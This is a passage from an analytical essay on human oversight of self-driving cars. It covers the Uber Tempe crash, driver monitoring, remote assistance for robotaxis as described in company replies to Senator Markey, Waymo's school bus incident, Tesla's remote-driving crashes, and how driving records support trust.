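Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. So it repeatedly treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a new object that was either standing still or moving with the traffic. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

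Uber had also limited emergency braking in two ways. When the software detected an emergency that called for very hard braking, it waited one second without alerting the safety driver. Uber wanted that second for checking that the hazard was real. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely, not if braking could only reduce the speed of impact.

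The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors, so this is probably a best case. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

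The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her around the time of the crash. Phone records showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

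Vasquez would have had a clear view of Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. With the braking that police calculated was possible on that road, the car needed about 22 metres to stop from 44 mph. An attentive driver therefore had a little over four seconds to start braking, longer than the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. The NTSB concluded that Vasquez could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching.

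The NTSB blamed Vasquez's inattention on automation complacency, in which people check a system less as they come to rely on it. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, which fits that explanation, although one crash can't show how common such complacency is. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention doesn't explain her inattention, because her longest glance away came about 15 minutes after she reached public roads.

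Uber told safety drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The company had stopped putting a second person in the car, and it rarely used its cameras to check whether drivers complied. Uber had never reprimanded Vasquez, and in late 2017 it had given her a performance reward. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor.

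Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The television station KTNV reported that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed it.

### What driver monitoring can measure

One of the two main kinds of sensor that carmakers use to check that a driver is supervising is in the steering wheel. It detects force or touch, but it cannot show where the driver is looking. A driver can nudge the wheel absently, and Bainbridge described a similar weakness in making plant operators keep a log, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

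A camera can estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, whether her eyelids are closing and sometimes whether she is holding a phone. Liang and colleagues conclude that physical readiness and visual attention consistently predict takeover time well, while physiological signals such as heart rate are promising but harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a phone adds more than a second to takeover time. But a camera would probably miss automation bias, because a driver who sees a lorry and waits for the car to brake looks fully attentive.

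The timings from Tempe suggest how a camera might help. Suppose a camera had triggered a warning whenever Vasquez looked down for three seconds. During her last glance, the warning would have come about three seconds before the impact, and she would have had to start braking within 1.7 seconds to stop short of Herzberg. She had taken three seconds to respond earlier in the trip, when the system announced that it was disengaging.

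That final warning would probably have come too late, but seven of her glances in the last three minutes before the crash lasted at least three seconds. If the system had ended the drive after the first few, or alerted a supervisor, she might not have been looking down when a pedestrian was ahead. Monitoring may do more good by changing how people behave over a whole drive than by warning them at the last moment. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

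In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen the attention warnings in Autopilot, its level 2 driver-assistance system. The recall came during an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. The agency closed that investigation in April 2024, after identifying 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the stronger warnings were still crashing.

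These crashes show that the earlier warnings left a serious problem and that the new ones did not eliminate it. But to measure how much the update helped, investigators would need to compare crash rates per mile before and after it, for similar drivers on similar roads.

### Counting crashes that didn't happen

Defenders of human supervision can object that evidence from crash investigations is one-sided, because investigators seldom study the crashes that supervisors prevented. Apart from the death in Tempe, Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and incidents while driving itself between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. In one of the others, an oncoming vehicle entered the Uber car's lane, and the safety driver steered away and hit a parked car, which was probably much better than a head-on collision.

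There is also evidence that people can react quickly outside the laboratory. Liang and colleagues cite a study of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers and calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' mostly simulated studies. The 1.14-second average covers only takeovers that happened, so it can't include drivers who never noticed that anything was wrong.

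*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the habit of treating variation in human performance as a liability. It argues that few of the usual safety measures would work without people's ability to adapt. A driver who slows down because a child is leaning out of a bicycle seat is adapting. This ability is a good reason not to treat drivers merely as a source of error, but they can adapt only to what they have noticed.

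Safety drivers' successes are hard to count because nobody sees what would have happened if they hadn't taken over. After a takeover, Uber's drivers could press one of two icons on a tablet, "Critical" for a potential hazard or "Autonomy" for behaviour that was usually just odd. Their choice recorded what they thought was about to happen. Cautious drivers take over early, sometimes when the car would have been fine. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation without the takeover, but they have to guess how everyone else on the road would have reacted.

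Crash totals don't show how well drivers catch the car's mistakes either. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million kilometres and its driver catches 99 of them. A better version makes ten over the same distance, and the driver, who now trusts the car more, catches nine. A still better version makes one, and the driver misses it. If every missed mistake causes a crash, all three versions have one crash per million kilometres, even though the share of mistakes the driver catches falls from 99% to 90% to zero.

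To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what happened after every dangerous mistake, including those that drivers corrected. Companies would have to release recordings of takeovers, near misses and crashes, along with the software's predictions and where the driver was looking in the seconds before each one. They would also have to report how far the cars had driven and how long each driver had gone without needing to intervene. If drivers missed a growing share of mistakes as mistakes became rarer, that would support Bainbridge's pessimism, but if they kept catching nearly all of them, that would be strong evidence against applying it to cars.

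Companies could test monitoring more directly by giving different attention warnings to randomly chosen groups of drivers and comparing their crashes and missed mistakes. Where real mistakes are too rare, researchers could stage failures on a test track, but this would be slow and expensive because volunteers would need to drive for weeks without incident before the failure came. Researchers couldn't keep drivers alert by making the software fail more often, since Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting it.

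## Whether remote helpers provide real oversight

When a driverless taxi's software needs a person's judgement, it sends a question to a worker in an operations centre, who may have been helping another car a minute earlier. The worker doesn't have to sit through an uneventful drive, which avoids much of the boredom that Bainbridge warned about. But she can help only if the software detects that it needs help, and she has to make sense of an unfamiliar street within seconds.

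In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent questions about this work to seven companies: Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which mostly carry passengers or develop cars that do. His office combined the replies into one file, which opens with Aurora's, by Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The companies wrote partly to defend themselves, but their letters give many details about who can do what to a car remotely.

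### From the car's question to its next move

Waymo explains its process in its letter to Markey. For the taxi stuck behind a stopped van, it would go roughly like this:

1. The software finds the situation ambiguous and sends a request. A Waymo car may do this even when it could confidently proceed alone.
2. Waymo's system finds a free worker with the right certificate. Tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle.
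3. The car keeps performing the driving task while it waits. If the van drives off, the question no longer matters. Waymo says its cars settle the vast majority of requests by themselves before a worker answers.
4. If the van is still there, the worker looks at the scene and suggests a path round it. On average, the car has its answer "a matter of seconds" after asking.
5. The car compares the path with what its sensors now detect, and follows it, delays or refuses. Waymo cites a video in which a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it.
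6. The worker returns to a pool and waits for a question from some other car.

Waymo says it didn't design these requests for avoiding collisions in real time. At 50 km/h a car travels about 70 metres in five seconds, so if a child runs into the road, the car has to brake long before anyone in an operations centre could answer.

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary findings from the NTSB on a collision in Santa Monica, California. A pupil got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The worker could do nothing about the collision but was useful afterwards, when someone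 had to talk to people and decide where the car should wait.

Waymo also stresses that its workers don't continuously monitor any car. Markey had compared them to aircraft dispatchers, and Waymo objected that a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish. Waymo's description of the job is fair, but it means that nobody is watching when a car makes a mistake without asking for help. A driver in the seat might notice such a mistake, while a remote assistant will probably learn of it only after something has gone wrong.

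### Who may move the car, and from where

Every company told Markey that its cars can drive without remote help. The companies differ on whether a worker may ever move a car directly. The speeds and places below come from their letters, and some of the delays come from later correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | Can a remote worker move the vehicle directly? | Where the workers are | One-way delay |
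|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Only a stopped car, forward at 2 mph with fixed steering angles, to get it off a high-speed road | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort: takes control at 2 mph or less and may drive at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |
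| Aurora | No | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |

Waymo said in February that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's workers can also tell a car to move a short distance forwards or backwards without taking over the driving.

A remote worker's advice can matter a good deal even when the worker can't drive the vehicle. May Mobility's workers can approve a manoeuvre that takes the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". If a written rule forbids crossing a solid line, a worker with this power could lift the rule for one van. The vehicle can still reject or postpone the manoeuvre if the road isn't clear. This is fairly close to having a person decide whether to make an exception and leaving the timing to the software.

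The delays in the table cover only data transmission, not the worker's thinking time. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on its investigation, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. At Tesla's maximum of 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, far enough to hit a post that the worker thought was still ahead. Another tenth of a second matters little when a remote assistant already takes several seconds to answer, provided that the car checks the answer against the current scene. The delay therefore matters most for Tesla, which did not give a figure for its own.

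For the same reason, the extra 100 milliseconds of delay to the Philippines seems a weak argument against Waymo's overseas centres. A stronger worry is whether the workers there know American roads. They need a Philippine driving licence but not a US one. Waymo says it trains them on local US road rules and leaves the most complex and urgent tasks to a team in the United States.

### How thinly Waymo spreads its workers

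Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per worker:

$$\frac{3000}{70} \approx 43$$

Not all the vehicles are on the road at once, so the number that might need help is smaller. Waymo's fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Assuming its cars average 15 mph, including stops, about 1,600 are on the road at a typical moment, or 23 for each worker.

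The same figures give an upper limit on the human attention available per ride. Seventy workers on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was providing about 400,000 trips a week, which leaves 106 seconds of work per trip, even if the workers never paused and did nothing else. A taxi ride usually takes much longer than that, so people cannot be secretly driving the cars. The cars could still need help often, since the same staff could handle up to ten requests per trip if each took ten seconds. These figures date from February, and Waymo has since expanded well beyond the six cities it served then.

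Answering short questions is probably easier on a person's attention than supervising a drive, but it still tires people, and companies manage that fatigue differently. May Mobility gives its workers a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes, plus a lunch break. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo lets workers log out when they are tired, and its system reassigns their tasks.

### Five findings and one missing number

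Markey's staff found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote workers intervene. They also found that Waymo was the only one with workers overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of workers had no US driving licence. Delays varied widely, and each company had apparently set its own limit. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the staff doubted this because of an incident with a school bus in Austin.

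The companies gave several reasons for withholding the number. Waymo said that it was a trade secret and would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. Tesla also cited trade secrets. Nuro added that detailed answers could create security weaknesses or compromise privacy. May Mobility argued that publishing figures could mislead people because its rate kept changing and companies have no standard way of measuring it. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and offered a private briefing. Motional gave no rate but reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That share could have fallen because the vehicles handle such obstacles better or because other kinds of request have become more common.

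May Mobility makes a good point about measurement. One company might count every question its cars send, including those the cars then resolve themselves, while another counts only the answers its cars use. A car that requests help even when its uncertainty is slight could also be safer than one that rarely requests it. Frequent intervention wouldn't by itself show that the cars are less autonomous than advertised, though Markey's staff treat it as evidence of this.

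Waymo similarly argued that the raw number of requests is not material to how well its software performs. But Markey had also asked what proportion of remote sessions led a person to change the vehicle's driving plan. That figure excludes questions the car resolved alone, so Waymo's objection doesn't apply to it. The trade-secret argument is harder to dismiss, but it is a reason to withhold the figures from competitors, not from a regulator that can keep them confidential. Waymo objected to putting them in a letter that Markey might publish "without legal assurance of proper protections".

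### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a remote worker giving a car a wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms (hinged stop signs). The street has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait.

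An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on the bus's own side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. None of the six vehicles hit anyone, and nobody was hurt.

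Markey's staff wondered whether the worker lacked a US licence or had received outdated images over a slow connection. The worker's location makes overseas staffing an unlikely explanation. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems unlikely to have mattered, since the car was stationary and the arms were still out when it set off again. The NTSB has not determined the cause. Four vehicles had already passed the bus when the worker answered, which may have made "No" look plausible, but that is a guess.

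The car was already doing the right thing when it asked, and it had the authority to reject the answer. I think the problem with Waymo's assurance about bad advice is that a car usually asks for a fact when its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has little basis for overruling the reply.

Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are on at 70%, and workers get such questions wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", a sensible calculation gives

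$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.02}{0.70 \times 0.02 + 0.30 \times 0.98} \approx 0.045$$

so the probability that the signals are on falls from 70% to under 5%. If the software had started at 99%, the same "No" would have left it at 67%, and the car should have stayed where it was. (The numbers are invented, and Waymo's software may weigh answers differently.) The power to reject advice protects people well when the car has strong evidence of its own, as with the cyclist in Waymo's video. It protects them much less when the car has asked because it can't tell.

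Waymo also describes the safeguard as applying to *unsafe* paths. A car can check whether a path is free of people and vehicles, but passing a school bus with its stop arms out is illegal even when nobody is in the way, because a child may step out. A safety check that enforced only safe distances, as RSS does, could have approved the path. A rule against passing wouldn't have been enough either, because the car would still have needed to know whether the arms were out.

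A company could respond by requiring two workers to agree before a car passes anything that might be a loading school bus. With the numbers above, a second independent "No" would lower the probability that the signals are active to about one in a thousand. But two people looking at the same unclear image might well make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller. The car would also spend more time waiting behind parked buses, which seems a minor drawback here.

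The worker had a lot of influence but little control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. The worker's answer to a question about lights determined whether a car passed children boarding a bus. Waymo could give its workers more information by having the car show what it will do after each possible answer.

The public knows about this case largely because the bus carried cameras. The incident is one of a longer series. In November, the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into the series, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB's inquiry could take 12 to 14 months from January, CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

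### When the remote worker does the driving

Tesla's remote workers sometimes drive the car themselves. When they do, the software makes no separate judgement that could protect people from a steering mistake. Tesla has reported five crashes during remote driving, all listed in UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarises reporting by the website Electrek. None of the cars had passengers.

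| Month and city | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was in the car in the two earliest cases. In July 2025 the monitor asked for help because the car wouldn't move. A remote worker took over, sped up, turned left and drove over the kerb into a fence. Having one person in the car and another working remotely didn't prevent the crash, although the low speed must have limited the damage.

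The Houston crash shows why these jobs are hard. The car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help getting out. According to Tesla's report to the regulator, which the crash tracker Platform Aeronaut reproduces as *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car entered a grassy slope during the remote recovery and the worker then hit the stump. As Bainbridge would have expected, the awkward manoeuvre fell to a person, who had to perform it through cameras and could not walk over to look at the grass first.

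The reports are also difficult to search. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes a form for each crash, and the Houston form records the automated driving system as "Verified Engaged" even though the narrative describes a worker recovering the car. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the Houston crash was the third such crash but the first that Tesla had coded as remote operation. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's newsletter highly critical of Tesla, found that Tesla had marked the system as engaged in all five reports. In two of them, Tesla had left the remote worker out of the form field, and only the narrative mentions the worker.

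Companies can ask the NHTSA to keep crash narratives confidential, and Tesla used to do so. Tesla also did not answer Markey's question about crashes in which remote help had played a part. Two of the five crashes had already happened by 26 March 2026, the date of Tesla's letter.

Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, and remote workers were driving in five of them, or about 12%. They presumably drive a much smaller share of the distance, since Tesla calls remote driving a last resort. But they take over in tight places where scrapes are likely, and a dented dumpster shouldn't count the same as a crash that injures someone. The record is also hard to judge without the number of takeovers, because five crashes would be alarming in 50 takeovers but good in 50,000, given how awkward the work is.

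The same newsletter checked more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 and found none that described a remote worker driving. This fits the companies' claim that their remote workers only advise. It doesn't show that advice is harmless, because the car in Austin hit nothing and so left no such crash to report.

### When many cars need help at once

During a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other vehicles. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, say this happened because the cars could not cope without traffic lights.

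A power failure is particularly hard on a shared pool of helpers because many cars need help at the same time. Suppose 70 workers take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 requests arrive evenly over an hour, they take up about 12% of the workers' time. If all 1,000 arrive in the same minute, the last car waits about seven minutes. (These numbers are invented, not an estimate of what happened in San Francisco.) One worker for every 43 cars may therefore be more than enough on an ordinary day and still be far too few in a blackout.

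Companies usually say that if a remote helper doesn't reply, the car will make a safe stop. Aurora, for example, says that its lorries would pull safely off the freeway. This works well for one vehicle beside a hard shoulder, but less well for dozens of taxis at dark junctions, where a stationary car may block a bus or an ambulance. Markey's staff point out that the companies are assuming their cars can reach a safe stop without advice, and events in San Francisco suggest that this assumption should be tested under the worst conditions.

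Zoox tells Markey that it monitors its workers' load in real time and can bring in more workers, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of taxis available. Those measures should help if demand builds slowly. For a sudden blackout, a written rule seems better than any number of workers. Human drivers generally treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, and a car that reliably did the same would need much less remote help.

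### A second opinion, or oversight in name only?

Supporters of remote help can argue that it gives an already competent car a second opinion. The car drives itself, requests help when it is uncertain and can reject the advice. Markey (2026), in a letter asking the NHTSA to investigate the practice, concedes that remote workers "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. The Santa Monica incident, in which a worker moved the car to the kerb, supports this view.

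A critic can answer that remote helpers aren't overseeing a car if they see only the cases it selects and it can ignore their answers. On this view, they mainly give the public the impression that someone is in charge. The first claim is right if "oversight" means noticing a car's mistakes and stopping them. The assistants Waymo describes don't do that, and Waymo doesn't claim that they do.

Whether remote workers provide a useful second opinion depends on numbers that the companies have not published. Suppose cars ask 10,000 questions and would get 100 of them wrong without help, while workers answer 99% correctly. The workers fix 99 of the cars' 100 mistakes, but they also give wrong answers to 99 of the 9,900 questions that the cars would have got right. If the cars follow every answer, they make 100 mistakes, as many as they would without help. If the cars reject nine in ten of those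 99 wrong answers and follow all the right ones, they make about 11. Workers who were right 99.9% of the time would reduce the total to about ten even if the cars followed every answer.

So it isn't enough to know that a person was available, or even how often a person answered. To tell the two readings apart, companies would need to disclose:

- how many requests their cars make per thousand miles, and how many they settle before a worker replies;
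- how often a worker's answer changes what the car does;
- how often workers are wrong, and how often the car follows a wrong answer or rejects a right one;
- how many serious mistakes the cars make without asking anyone;
- how long cars wait for an answer, including during the busiest hour of the year;
- for remote driving, how many takeovers there are and how far the workers drive.

The view that remote workers provide a second opinion would be right if cars asked for help before most of their serious mistakes and the workers' answers usually prevented those mistakes. But if cars made most of their serious mistakes without asking, or had usually acted before the answer arrived, remote help would add very little to safety, though it could still help get stuck taxis moving.

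Some of these figures should be easy to produce. Waymo says it logs every interaction and measures its workers by correctness and handling time, and May Mobility searches a database for sessions that a worker could have handled better. Mistakes that a car makes without asking for help are harder to count, because someone has to find them. Engineers could review a random sample of ordinary driving, or compare a company's logs with outside recordings, such as those from the cameras on Austin's school buses.

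Independent checks have not established whether remote helpers provide real oversight. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, spent several days at a site and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry guide to remote assistance. The audit covered training, procedures and whether the work counted as assistance or as driving. It makes it more credible that Waymo's workers don't drive the cars, but a well-trained worker following the right procedure can still answer "No" when the lights are flashing.

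The federal crash database doesn't fill the gap either. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any point in the previous 30 seconds. It doesn't require them to report how many vehicles they operate, how far those vehicles travel, or wrong answers from remote helpers that end without a crash. NHTSA already handles commercially confidential material in crash reports, so it could collect records of remote interventions on similar terms and publish totals with common definitions. This would address May Mobility's objection that the figures aren't comparable, and most of Waymo's objection about competitors.

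## Whether a good driving record is enough for trust

Companies disclose much less about remote help than about crashes. Waymo keeps its rate of remote interventions secret but publishes its mileage and injury crashes. By its count, its driverless cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If that is right, a passenger might reasonably trust the car because of its record, without caring whether a person is helping it or what its engineers programmed it to do.

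### What it means to trust a car

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. By this definition, nobody needs to trust a parked taxi, because it can't hurt them. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. Someone may distrust a robotaxi but take it anyway because nothing else is running at 2 a.m.

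Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system only as much as its performance in the current situation justifies. A rider might sensibly rely on a self-driving taxi on a dry street but not on a flooded one, and could not learn this from the taxi's average record, even an excellent one. Waymo filed a recall in May 2026 because its cars might slow down but not stop for deep water on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

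*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, misused automation when she looked away. Disuse also does harm, though the people it hurts are harder to identify. If a city bans a self-driving taxi service that has fewer crashes than human drivers, some people will be injured in crashes that the service would have avoided. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting how many deaths human drivers cause.

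### Knowing what a car will do, and knowing why

People can trust something because they can predict what it will do, or because they understand why it acts as it does. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, Danks (2017) writes that he trusts his computer because he knows how it will behave, and even when it will break down. He trusts his wife because he knows her beliefs and values, although she sometimes surprises him.

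Danks argues that it is hard to base trust in autonomous systems on prediction, because they are valuable partly for their ability to find good solutions nobody expected. His example is the Go program AlphaGo, which won a game against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move no human would have made. A learned planner can surprise people in the same way. The Tartu researchers, for example, were surprised that their cars gave way on the main road more often than not.

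Watching the car isn't enough, because people explain what they see by assuming that the driver thinks as they do. Danks imagines a ball rolling into the road. A human driver slows down because a child may be running after it, but a car might treat the ball only as an obstacle and swerve round it at full speed. A passenger who had seen the car avoid a hundred obstacles could easily assume that it would also allow for the child.

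A third possibility, which Danks doesn't discuss, is that passengers can rely on a fleet in the way an insurer relies on statistics about drivers. An insurer can predict roughly how many claims 100,000 drivers will make, even though it can't predict what a particular driver will do tomorrow and knows nothing about her reasons. A fleet's record seems a good basis for choosing a taxi, provided future rides resemble the ones in the record. It is less useful to a pedestrian who has to decide whether one particular car is about to stop.

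### How many miles without a death?

Deaths matter most, but they are too rare to show quickly whether driverless cars are safe. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark.

Suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers, with a rate of $r$ deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the probability of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $r$, one needs a distance at which such a clean record would happen by luck at most 5% of the time:

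$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Human drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in early July.

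This doesn't mean that Waymo has passed the test, because the calculation allows no deaths at all. Each death raises the distance required:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A death would count even if a speeding driver hit a stationary Waymo car, because the human rate also includes people killed by somebody else's mistake. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths, and says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. It advises against using national averages because risk varies so much from place to place. If the human death rate per mile on the streets where Waymo operates were half the national average, the distance Waymo would need to drive without a death would double to 550 million miles.

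Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would have about a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires roughly 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles for a car as deadly as a human driver. By then, much of the evidence would describe software that the company had replaced long before.

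Simulation offers a quicker but weaker answer. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on Waymo's own simulator. They also come from crashes that human drivers caused, so they can't show which new kinds of fatal crash the software might cause.

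### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Injuries happen often enough to count. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), Waymo claimed that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles through September 2025. Waymo's later updates put the reduction at 92%, then 94%, then 95% over 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in that last update.

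| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, and Waymo may have been lucky. But even if its cars would typically have had nine over this distance, about the most that fits the data, the reduction would still be around 85%, so chance can't explain the difference.

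The rise from 92% to 95% deserves more caution. Waymo's figures to December 2025 also imply three serious crashes, so Waymo counted no additional ones in the next 100 million miles, when human drivers would have had about 20. That may be a real improvement, but the latest total could still go up, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time.

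Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 involved one vehicle running into the back of another. Human drivers would have had 169 of these. The difference is much larger at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404.

### Building the human driver

Human drivers don't report every scrape, and nobody measures exactly how far they drive on each street. Waymo therefore has to construct its comparison.

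1. It takes police crash records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two human drivers hit each other after 100 miles each, that is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second figure is the fair comparison for a Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles.
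3. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
4. It gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

Every step is reasonable, but some change the result considerably. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The weighting by location may matter more, since the expected human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Even if Waymo's method had overestimated the overall human rate by a factor of two, the true reduction would still be about 64%.

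A more basic complaint is that the human drivers in the comparison include drunk, exhausted and distracted ones. That group is the right one for estimating what happens when Waymo rides replace ordinary driving, but the comparison doesn't show that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo accepts this, and explains that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

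The human drivers also have older cars on average. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, accounted for this when comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the gap.

Critics can also point out that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. Waymo has a good reply, which is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. The company has no equally good reply to the objection that its traffic data omit the time of day, which affects crash rates. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped. So the figures can't support trust on a freeway, in snow or in a town Waymo has never mapped.

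### The insurers' count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers removed duplicates from federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and read the descriptions to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A crash counted if an airbag went off, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not enough.

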